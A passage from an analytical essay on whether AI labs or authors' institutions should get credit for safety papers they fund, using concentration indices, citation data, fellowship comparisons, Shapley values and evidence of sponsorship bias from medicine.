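Suppose the researchers who wrote 7 of the 20 funded papers join the labs before publication and list only their new employers. Seven of 20 is 35 percent, about the rate at which Anthropic's past fellows joined the company. Lab A gains four papers, Lab B two and Lab C one, with each paper coming from a different institution. Under the institution rule, the labs' share rises from 30 to 37 percent and the index from 0.045 to 0.060. If the researchers list both their old and new institutions and the counter splits each paper equally between the two, the share rises only to 33.5 percent. The funder count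 stays at 50 percent in either case, because the same labs paid for the work.

This is probably a high estimate of the effect. Many fellows publish before they take a job, and the credit for a paper with several authors would rarely all move. People moving in the other direction would lower the labs' share, for example when an employee leaves for a university and lists only that affiliation.

### Papers and citations

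Counting citations instead of papers usually makes companies look larger. Strauss and colleagues' data on generative AI as a whole are detailed enough to calculate the index both ways. The last row adds the missing citations for OpenAI's 2022 paper.

| Measure | Share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 21% | 0.132 |
| Citations | 48% | 0.168 |
| Citations, including the missing ones | 51% | 0.162 |

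Counting citations instead of papers more than doubles the three companies' share. The index changes less, partly because it was already close to its minimum of 0.091 and partly because Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which have many papers, have much smaller shares of citations.

Adding the missing citations raises the labs' combined share but lowers the concentration index. The extra citations go to OpenAI, which reduces Google's share from 35 to 33 percent and spreads the total a little more evenly. As with the host programme, the index and the labs' share don't always move together, so a study of the labs' influence should report both.

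A funder count would also give companies a larger share if it counted citations instead of papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report that papers with industry funding averaged 304 citations, compared with 171 for papers with only public or nonprofit funding and 49 for papers with no acknowledged funding. Industry funded just under 10 percent of the papers, but multiplying each average by the number of papers in its group gives industry-funded papers about 22 percent of the citations. That percentage is approximate, since the averages imply far more total citations than Gnewuch and Ruas report analysing.

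Suppose that in the invented field, papers the labs wrote or funded each receive twice as many citations as the others. The labs then have 40 percent of the citations under the institution rule and 67 percent under the funder rule. One person could therefore correctly report the labs' share of the field as 30 percent by counting papers by institution, while another could correctly report 67 percent by counting citations by funder.

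Rankings by citations are also unstable. In *The state of global AI safety research*, the first edition of ETO's analysis, American universities such as Carnegie Mellon published the most articles, and Google led among highly cited ones. In the next edition, Google ranked first for all articles and Carnegie Mellon for highly cited ones. In the current data, Carnegie Mellon has the most articles and Tsinghua the most highly cited ones. Research output may have changed, but some of the movement could come from improvements in ETO's records of authors' affiliations, which were reported in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

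Expert ratings might be a better guide to a paper's value than citations, but they take a lot of work. Zach Stein-Perlman planned to ask safety researchers to score every paper in his *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023-2024*. He gave up, largely because he expected trouble finding people to do it.

### Conference papers and blog posts

The choice of publications changes the order of the labs more than it changes the measured concentration among them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes blog posts as well as papers. Its sections on the labs list 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. Compared with the conference tracker, Anthropic moves from last place to first:

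| Lab | Share of the three labs' conference papers | Share of their outputs in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 46% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 22% | 44% |

The Herfindahl index for the three labs is 0.36 for the conference papers and 0.35 for the review. It hardly changes because one lab has a little under half of the total in both, and the index does not depend on which lab that is. Reporting only the index would therefore hide the main difference between the two samples.

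The review and the tracker differ in more than the type of publication they count. The review covers one year, from late 2024 to late 2025, while the tracker goes back to 2019, before Anthropic existed. The review's team also selected its outputs, keeping about 700 of more than 2,000 links to papers, organisations and posts, according to its *Methodology*. Still, the AI Safety Index's list puts the three labs in the same order as the review.

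### What a funder count would need

A proper funder count needs more than the names in the acknowledgements. Most of the necessary information exists somewhere, but only some of it is public:

| Information needed | What is public |
|---|---|
| The papers each programme produced | MATS publishes a list. OpenAI does not appear to have published one for the Fast Grants. |
| Who paid each author during the work | Authors often acknowledge stipends but seldom mention salaries. |
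| How much each funder gave | Anthropic and MATS publish standard rates. Few papers give amounts. |
| The value of free computing | Companies publish list prices and some limits on awards, but not how much each researcher used. |
| Who paid into shared funds | UK AISI gives OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, but not those of the other companies. |

Conference rules fill some of these gaps. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* covers sources of support and financial relationships such as part-time jobs and sabbaticals at companies, but authors don't have to report amounts. They also don't have to declare an organisation already listed as their primary affiliation, so a reader has to check both the affiliations and the statement to find every company involved.

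Authors may not disclose all their industry ties, either. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) looked for ties between researchers and social media companies. Even researchers with ten years of industry funding and collaboration disclosed such ties in only about 58 percent of their papers. If researchers disclosed lab funding at that rate in the invented field's 20 funded papers, a funder count would include about 12 of them, and the labs' share would be 42 percent instead of 50. Safety researchers may well disclose more, particularly if they are proud of a fellowship.

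Open databases of grants are improving quickly. OpenAlex's *After Researchfish* reports more than 16 million award records from about 30,000 funders, with over half of the records linked to a publication or other output. The records have fields for the amount, the currency and the funded outputs, which are most of the data required for a funder count. OpenAlex is also searching the full text of papers for funders' names.

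These databases work best for traditional funders of science. In *Open funding metadata*, Kramer (2026) tested OpenAlex on 5,004 publications funded by the Dutch Research Council and found funding information for 78 percent. Commercial databases did about as well or slightly better. But the funders Kramer lists as supplying data directly to OpenAlex are public agencies and charities, not AI companies.

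Lab fellowships are also harder to match to papers than public grants. Crossref, a nonprofit that keeps records of publications, analyzed the grants registered with it in *Piecing together the Research Nexus*. Of the links it found between grants and publications, 99 percent came from comparing award numbers and funders' names. Only 40 percent of the European Union's registered grants were linked to any publication, the highest rate among the funders listed. A fellow who thanks "the Anthropic Fellows Program" gives no award number, so this method would probably not link the paper to the fellowship.

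The labs could fix much of this themselves. OpenAlex invites private as well as public funders to supply their grant records. A lab that sent it a list of fellows, grants, amounts and resulting papers would let others count its support without revealing what it pays its own staff.

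## Whether the funder or the institution should get the credit

A company can pay for a paper, choose its question, supervise the work or supply the model, and it often does only some of these. The table compares seven programmes on six tests. Where the power to stop publication is marked "Unclear", for example, someone may still have it under the agreements researchers sign.

| Programme | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who supervises | Who employs the researcher | Whose models | Who can delay or stop publication |
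|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | Mentors propose, fellows choose | Anthropic staff | Not Anthropic | Mostly open models and public APIs | Unclear |
| MATS, with a lab mentor | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Often the mentor | Lab staff | Not the lab | Varies | Unclear |
| OpenAI Fast Grants | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | Applicant | Applicant's own institution | Usually a university or nonprofit | Unclear | Unclear |
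| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI staff | Unclear | Probably OpenAI's public models | Unclear |
| OpenAI research credits | OpenAI, in credits | Researcher | Researcher's own institution | University or other research body | OpenAI's public models | Not OpenAI, under its published policy |
| Thinking Machines safety grants | Thinking Machines, in credits | Applicant | Nobody at the company, apart from check-ins | Not Thinking Machines | Open-weight models | Thinking Machines, if the paper mentions it or uses its materials |
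| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | Applicant | Applicant's own institution, with calls from UK AISI | University or nonprofit | Varies | Unclear |

The people who direct a research project often aren't the ones who pay for it. At MATS, a lab employee may direct a project that a charity pays for. MATS has mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the same charity supports the research agendas of three competitors. Under the Fast Grants, OpenAI and Schmidt paid, and the researchers directed their own work. A lab would therefore get credit for a MATS paper because its employee directed the research, but for a Fast Grants paper because it helped fund it.

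The last column matters most for independence and has the most gaps. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval to publish. That description fits Thinking Machines' terms but not OpenAI's policy on credits.

A lab could also have a say in a fellow's paper even if the fellow's agreement doesn't give it one. If the mentor is a co-author and the lab reviews its employees' papers, the fellow's paper has to pass the same review. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), a study of technology companies' money in universities, cites leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its public relations staff on certain topics. It is unclear whether any lab treats fellows' papers this way.

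### The case for the funder

The simplest argument for crediting the funder is that the paper might not exist without the money. Few people can work full-time for four months without pay, and one fellow's computing can cost $60,000. The same argument applies to the fellow and the mentor. If all three were essential, each could claim full credit for the same paper.

The Shapley value is a standard way in game theory to divide credit among contributors. It gives each contributor the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined the project. If a paper needs all three of its contributors, each one joins last and completes it in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

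Now suppose a charity would have paid if the company had not. The four contributors can join in 24 orders. The company's arrival completes the paper in only two of them, when the fellow and the mentor come first and the charity comes last. The company's share therefore falls from a third to a twelfth, and the fellow and the mentor get five twelfths each. The last twelfth goes to the charity, which paid nothing, so this would be an odd way to credit a real paper. But the company's share should fall, because its money made less difference.

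The same reasoning applies to models. OpenAI's fellows get only API credits, so anyone else's cash could have bought them the same access.

It is very hard to know what would have happened without the money. A fellow might have dropped the project, done it more slowly at a university, or joined another programme. The best available comparison is probably with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 100 fellows wrote 60 papers and 100 of these applicants wrote 35 over the same period, the programme would have added about 25 papers. Even that could be too high, since the rejected applicants may have been slightly weaker researchers to begin with.

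It could also be too low. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for a fellow whom Anthropic supported, Anthropic's money left Coefficient Giving with more to spend on someone else. OpenAI turned down 98 percent of the proposals for its Fast Grants, which suggests that good applicants are not scarce, so the spare money probably reached another researcher. Anthropic would then deserve credit for an extra paper, though not necessarily for the one that lists it as a funder.

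A company that sets the research agenda has a better claim to credit than one that only pays. Anthropic says its fellows work on questions "aligned with Anthropic's overall research priorities", while applicants for the Fast Grants proposed their own. But this supports crediting whoever directs the research, and lab mentors at MATS do that without their employers paying. A mentor who contributes enough ideas becomes an author, so the lab already gets credit for those ideas when authors are counted. Giving the lab more credit as the funder because its staff had the ideas would count them twice.

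The company also bears the cost, which is the best reason to record its spending. But Anthropic hires some of its fellows, so the program saves it some money on recruitment. Suppose a fellowship costs $125,000, 35 percent of fellows join the company, and it would otherwise have spent $100,000 to find and test each of those recruits. Then the average fellowship saves $35,000 in recruitment costs, and the company's net spending on research is $90,000 per fellow. The $100,000 is a guess, but comparing a lab with a foundation requires some adjustment of this kind, because a foundation doesn't hire the people it funds.

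### The case for the institution

The authors did the work and are responsible for it. Someone who finds a mistake in the circuit-tracing paper will write to Michael Hanna, not to whoever approved his stipend. This is a good reason to credit authors, but a weaker reason to credit the institutions they list. The University of Amsterdam gets credit for that paper only because Hanna listed it. The University of Virginia would have a much better claim to a paper by Yu Meng and a student, because it employs Meng and gives them both somewhere to work.

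Counting OpenAI as a funder of Meng's paper doesn't imply that OpenAI wrote it, so the argument that funding is not authorship isn't a reason to avoid counting funders. ICMJE's rules support that distinction, but they only determine whose names go on the paper.

The more serious objection is that counting papers by funder would let companies buy a reputation for safety research. A paper by two Anthropic fellows costs about $250,000, so $5 million would pay for 20. A lab whose own staff write 12 papers a year could raise its total to 32 without hiring any safety researchers. The Next Web's criticism of OpenAI's fellowship reflects a similar suspicion.

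The tobacco industry did something like this through the Council for Tobacco Research, which Abdalla and Abdalla describe. Cigarette companies used the council to fund university scientists. In 1986 it boasted of having spent over $130 million on independent research that had led to nearly 2,600 papers, or about $50,000 per paper. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The industry was, in effect, using a count of what it had funded as a legal defence. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

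AI companies' safety programmes differ in an important way, because most of their fellows study the dangers of the companies' own kind of product. Abdalla and Abdalla admit that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect and was chosen partly to provoke a gut reaction. They don't claim that technology companies set out to distort research.

Their example of the Partnership on AI is closer to lab-funded fellowships. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies founded it in 2016 to study good practice in AI, and nonprofits and universities joined. Some outside members later complained that the nonprofits had no power and that their presence mainly made the partnership look legitimate. A fellowship could also make a company look legitimate if the fellows had no influence on how it builds its models.

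Leaving funders out of the count would not solve the problem. A company can still advertise its grants, and counting by affiliation would have hidden the tobacco industry's funding, because the scientists worked at universities. Companies can also gain affiliations by hiring fellows before their papers come out. It would be better to publish the funding and label it clearly. If OpenAI funded 20 papers that university researchers wrote, reporting the funding would be useful, but saying that OpenAI produced the papers would be false.

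### Who bears the cost

The best rule depends on what the count is for. If it is meant to show who pays for safety research, it should credit the funder. Who pays matters because published research is close to what economists call a public good. Once a paper is out, every lab can use it, including those that paid nothing.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained why large members tend to pay more than their share of such goods. They asked why the United States spent a larger part of its income on defence than its smaller NATO allies did. In their model, each country buys defence until another unit would cost more than the country thinks it is worth. The country that values defence most keeps buying after the others stop, and its allies can rely on what it has bought.

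The same could happen with two labs. Suppose a safety paper costs $120,000. The first is worth $380,000 to the larger lab, and each further paper is worth $20,000 less than the one before. Every paper is worth half as much to the smaller lab. The results are:

- on its own, the larger lab would fund 14 papers, since the 14th is worth exactly $120,000 to it;
- on its own, the smaller lab would fund 8;
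- together, the larger lab funds 14 and the smaller lab none, because a 15th is worth only $50,000 to the smaller lab;
- the best number for the two labs combined is 16, since the 16th is worth $80,000 to one and $40,000 to the other.

The larger lab gets two thirds of the benefit but pays the whole cost, and it still funds two papers too few. The split is this extreme only because the example ignores how spending affects what each lab can afford. Olson and Zeckhauser show that the imbalance is milder once the model includes this. It can even disappear when members want the good so much that they don't cut back as others contribute more. Their example is Britain in the Second World War, which kept up its war effort as the United States mobilised. A lab that thought a disaster was close might do the same.

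Their figures for 1964 broadly fit the theory. Of the 14 members in their table, the United States had the largest economy and spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg had the smallest and spent 1.7 percent. Across all 14, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence is 0.49. Portugal, the main exception, had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 percent, and leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.73. Much of Portugal's spending served its own purposes, because it was fighting wars in its African colonies. Zeckhauser later wrote that the pattern had held in many other settings, including OPEC's cuts in oil production, where Saudi Arabia is the biggest producer.

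The charity Coefficient Giving and its main backer supply nearly all of MATS's cash, and the labs' listed gifts are tiny by comparison. The labs benefit from MATS's papers and recruit its fellows. They may give little money because someone else already gives enough, a possibility that a count of authors can't reveal.

However, this doesn't prove free-riding. The labs also contribute their mentors' time, which the donation figures don't include, and nobody knows what they would pay if Coefficient Giving stopped. In the theory, the "larger" member is the one that values the good more, not necessarily the richer one. A charity that exists partly to reduce risks from AI may value safety research more than a company does.

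### Paying for research and producing it

Economists who study local government have useful terms for these two roles, providing and producing. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) argues against the view that a city region with many small governments needs one big one, partly because a government can provide a service without producing it.

*The Organization of Local Public Economies* (1987), a report by ACIR, an American commission on relations between levels of government, distinguishes providing a service from producing it. For example, a town provides rubbish collection when it decides to have rubbish collected twice a week, raises the money and checks the quality. Whoever runs the lorries produces the service, whether that is the town itself, a neighbouring town or a private firm.

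When a lab's own staff write a paper, the lab both provides and produces the research. Under the Fast Grants, OpenAI and Schmidt provided research that universities produced. In a MATS stream with an Anthropic mentor, the charity and MATS provide the research, and the fellow and mentor produce it. Anthropic's fellowship is harder to classify because the company provides the research and its mentors help produce it. The ACIR report describes a similar overlap in schools, where teachers and students produce an education together.

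With these terms, a reader can credit both OpenAI and Virginia for Meng's paper without suggesting that they did the same thing. But the comparison with local government is limited, because people who use a town's services can vote out officials who provide them badly, while the public has no vote on which safety research a lab funds, even though it benefits from that research.

The ACIR report also recommends that people "get what they pay for and pay for what they get". When a lab funds research that helps everyone, it gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to favour topics especially useful to itself.

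### Who has the skills

A government that wants to know where people who can study a model's internal workings are should count authors and ignore funders. OpenAI's grant to Meng is not evidence of the skills of OpenAI's staff. Fractional counting is the best of the five rules for this purpose, but counting people may be better. If six employees of a lab wrote 12 papers together and 24 university researchers wrote another 12, the two institutions would have equal totals under fractional counting, but the university would have four times as many experienced people.

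Affiliations also go out of date. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company, so a list based on their old papers would put some of them at the wrong institution. Someone looking for current skills should check where the authors work now, though this is the wrong way to decide which institution deserves credit for the paper.

Author lists can also mislead about who did what. A mentor named on ten papers may have run none of the experiments, and a fellow may have relied heavily on the mentor for the idea. A contribution statement, such as the one in the debate paper, is more useful than the order of the names.

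### Who is independent

Anyone judging a paper's independence should count all ties to the company, including pay, supervision, credits, shares, and any right to review the paper. The prospect of a job is also a tie, and possibly a strong one for a fellow who hopes to join Anthropic after the programme.

Counting affiliations misses many of these ties. The circuit-tracing paper and the debate paper both have Anthropic employees among their authors. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* list no AI company among their affiliations, but the first relied on credits from OpenAI and the second received money from a fund that OpenAI and Anthropic support.

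Counting every tie equally would exaggerate how much power some companies have. A few hundred dollars of credits gives a company very little influence over a tenured professor, but a right to block publication gives it a lot. The count should at least separate ties that let a company block a paper or end its author's income from those that don't. It should also name the company, since a fellow at Anthropic may be independent of Google.

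### How common ties are among academics

Abdalla and Abdalla tried to measure how many academics have such ties by searching the websites and CVs of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for evidence of money from 14 technology companies, including OpenAI. They counted a grant or award to the professor as direct funding. Their broader measure added past employment, including internships and consulting, and company money for graduate study.

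They could not classify many of the professors, so the table gives their percentages for the known cases and the range possible if all the unknown cases belonged to one category or the other.

| Faculty | Direct funding, known cases | Possible range | Any tie, known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% (77 of 149) | 29–73% | 84% (125 of 148) | 47–91% |
| Working on AI | 58% (48 of 83) | 36–74% | 88% (75 of 85) | 56–93% |
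| With a paper on AI ethics | 58% (19 of 33) | 39–71% | 97% (32 of 33) | 65–98% |

Professors who had written about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than other AI professors. They were somewhat more likely to have a tie of any kind (97 percent compared with 88 percent), but that is a difference of three people, since 32 of the 33 had a tie and 29 would have had one at the lower rate. The study therefore gives little reason to think that companies singled out ethicists. Its breakdown by university for AI faculty also doesn't add up to the totals, apparently because two rows repeat figures for the ethics group.

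In a smaller check of *Nature* and *Science*, Abdalla and Abdalla found that 10 of 17 opinion pieces about the ethics or social effects of AI had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies.

Both results show that ties were common at elite institutions by 2020, before most of the safety fellowships existed. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether the ties changed anyone's conclusions. If an internship ten years ago counts as a tie, almost no safety researcher will count as independent, and the label will not help distinguish between papers. A three-year limit, like the one in NeurIPS's funding rules, would be more useful.

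Abdalla and Abdalla favour something stricter than disclosure, and quote with approval a proposal to eliminate or severely curtail financial relationships between companies and professionals. They also accept that critical work on AI is nearly impossible unless companies give researchers access to their systems, and suggest laws to require such access. Without those laws, a safety researcher who refused all ties to companies would have to give up some of the most important subjects.

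### Citations and choice of topics

Gnewuch and colleagues used citations to measure influence. In their sample of AI papers from 2018 to 2022, the median paper with industry funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funder. Companies may cause some of this difference by supplying better equipment and publicity, but they may also choose researchers who would have been highly cited anyway.

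Their headline comparison is less reliable. They report that 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of unfunded papers. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers (570 ÷ 4,801 for industry). That calculation favours small groups, because an h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers. The industry group was about a fifth the size of the group with other funding, so it would have scored higher even if its papers were no better cited.

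Gnewuch and colleagues describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average, but papers in the other two groups cited their own group by an even larger margin. Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.8 years compared with 5.0 for unfunded papers. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and say that funding type accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 percent.

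This is at most weak evidence that companies steer the research they fund. The study covers AI in general and ends in 2022, so it includes almost none of the work discussed here. But it suggests that company-funded safety papers could attract more attention than others, which would give the companies more influence over the field than their share of papers implies.

Choice of topic is a more direct test. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 percent of university papers. The gap is consistent with companies avoiding awkward subjects, but it is small, and universities mostly neglected these subjects too. Strauss and colleagues classified papers by affiliation, which counted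 company-funded work at universities as academic, so the real gap between company-funded and independent research could be larger.

### Whether sponsors get favourable results

The best evidence that funding is associated with different findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 75 earlier papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It was a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence.

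| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 percent of other studies had favourable results, about 76 percent of sponsored studies would. The evidence on harms is too weak to support a conclusion either way. The last row suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers interpret their results.

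The standard checks for bias would not have caught the problem, because sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of them and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A company can follow good procedures and still get a favorable result, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. Peer reviewers of safety papers could easily miss a similar choice, such as a benchmark that happens to suit the sponsor's model.

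How far this applies to safety research depends on the paper. The comparison is closest when a lab's fellows test the lab's own model or a safety method it already uses, because the lab, like the sponsor of a drug trial, has a product and would like it to do well. The comparison is much weaker for a tool like the circuit-tracing library. The fellows demonstrated it on a Google model, and there is no obvious good or bad result for Anthropic.

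Even the direction of the bias can be unclear. A paper showing that a model deceives its users may embarrass the company that built it, but may also support the company's claims that AI is dangerous and that the company takes the danger seriously. Medicine offers less guidance on this kind of work. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about industry's effect on basic research than on clinical trials, though it calls the available information "not reassuring".

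Researchers could run a similar test on safety papers. They would collect papers that evaluate a particular lab's model or method, ask people who don't know who funded each paper to judge whether its result favours the lab, and compare papers with and without ties to that lab. They would need roughly 130 papers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 60 versus 76 percent. The conference tracker has 2,328 safety papers, so this might be possible, but only if enough of them evaluate a particular lab's model or method.

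### Reporting authorship, funding and supervision separately

Since no single rule answers all these questions, a count could include three things for each company: its share of the authors, its share of the funding, and whether its staff supervised the work. The table lists these for four real papers and the imagined one by Meng and a student.

| Paper | Lab | Share of authorship | Share of funding | Supervision by lab staff |
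|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-tracing library | Anthropic | 0.75 | Up to 1 | Yes |
| Debate | Anthropic | 0.30 | Unknown | Yes |
| *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* | OpenAI | 0 | Probably small | No sign of any |
| *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* | OpenAI | 0 | Perhaps 0.05–0.16 | No sign of any |
| Meng and a student | OpenAI | 0 | 0–0.50 | No |

The same method works for a whole field. In the invented field of 100 papers, lab staff wrote 30 and the labs funded another 20. Suppose lab employees also supervised 10 of those 20, along with 15 papers that a charity paid for. If in-house papers count under all three headings, the labs would have written 30 percent of the papers, funded 50 percent and supervised 55 percent. They would have some tie to 65 percent, and the other 35 percent would be independent of them. Each figure would be correct, and a reader could choose the one that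 fits the question.

Some medical research already reports funding and author affiliation separately. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. When industry was the only funder, 92 percent had results that favoured the sponsor, compared with 80 percent when there were other funders too. The figures were 91 percent for trials with an industry author and 79 percent for trials without one. Trials funded only by industry probably have industry authors more often, so these comparisons don't show which tie matters more. A count of affiliations alone would have missed the difference associated with funding. It would also be wrong to treat the trials without an industry author as independent, since industry helped pay for all of them.

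Separate figures would take more work to collect. Affiliations are on the first page, but supervision often isn't recorded anywhere. At 20 minutes per paper, reading the acknowledgements and contribution statements of the 999 safety papers from the first two conferences of 2026 would take 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. A language model could do most of the reading much faster, but it couldn't find information that the authors left out.

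Missing information would also distort the comparison, because a lab that published all its grants would appear to fund more research than one that kept them private, and might attract more criticism for it. The figures should therefore list papers with an unknown funder separately instead of counting them as unfunded.

Reporting three figures also makes it easier for companies to choose a flattering one. A lab could advertise the 50 percent of papers it funded to win praise for its generosity, then cite the 30 percent it wrote when accused of dominating the field. Combining the figures into a single score would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how much funding should count relative to authorship, which would restart the original argument.

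Assigning credit would take much less work if authors supplied the information themselves. In most papers, two sentences would be enough to say who paid each author, who proposed the question, who supervised the work, and whether anyone outside the author list could have delayed publication. The authors could write them in a few minutes, while an outsider might have to email several people to find out the same things.
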